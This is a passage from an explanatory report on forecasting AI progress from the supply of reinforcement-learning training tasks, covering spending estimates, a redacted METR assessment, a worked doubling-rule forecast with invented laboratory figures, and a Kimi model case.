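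Estimates of spending therefore vary widely. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing, puts Anthropic's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, while The Information reported a sum of over $1 billion. Both figures may be accurate, since the first is an outsider's estimate for two kinds of supplier and the second is a plan under discussion, but a forecast would differ greatly depending on which one it used.

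Privileged access is of limited help. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative because it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions. Globaia's summary reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing power or data, but had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work. Readers have to take the conclusion about data largely on trust.

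### Combining a learning curve with a supply of tasks

Someone inside a laboratory could still make a proper data-tracking forecast with the doubling rule that Och used for translation. The example below uses the published prices, but the laboratory and its scores are invented.

A laboratory has 5,000 spreadsheet tasks, and its model solves 40% of a separate test. To get a learning curve, it trains copies of the model on 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 tasks, and they score 32%, 36% and 40%. Each doubling adds 4 points. The laboratory will spend $15 million on new tasks next year. With N tasks in total at the end of the year, the forecast is

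score = 40 + 4 × log₂(N / 5,000).

| Price per task | New tasks | Doublings | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 75,000 | 4.0 | 56% |
| $1,000 | 15,000 | 2.0 | 48% |
| $2,000 | 7,500 | 1.3 | 45% |
| $4,500 (a $1,000 task, bought exclusively) | 3,333 | 0.7 | 43% |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The gain per doubling stays the same beyond 5,000 tasks. It can't do so forever, since no score can exceed 100%.
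- The new tasks are as good as the old ones and resemble the test as closely. Cheap tasks often fail on both counts.
- The laboratory can afford the training. At $2,400 of computing power per task, 15,000 tasks cost another $36 million and 75,000 cost $180 million, so computing power may set the limit before the supply of tasks does.
- The model and the training method don't change.

If the score had been rising by 7 points a year, the trend forecast would be 47%, too close to the middle estimate of 48% to distinguish. The two forecasts differ clearly only in a field where the laboratory has almost no tasks. If it started with 100 tasks, adding the same 15,000 would be 7.2 doublings and would raise the score by 29 points, if the curve held over that range.

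The Kimi case shows why the last assumption is the weakest. K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 points on its hacking test even with the specialised material removed, because Moonshot had greatly increased its training on other tasks. A laboratory that did the same could see its spreadsheet score rise above the trend without buying any new spreadsheet tasks.
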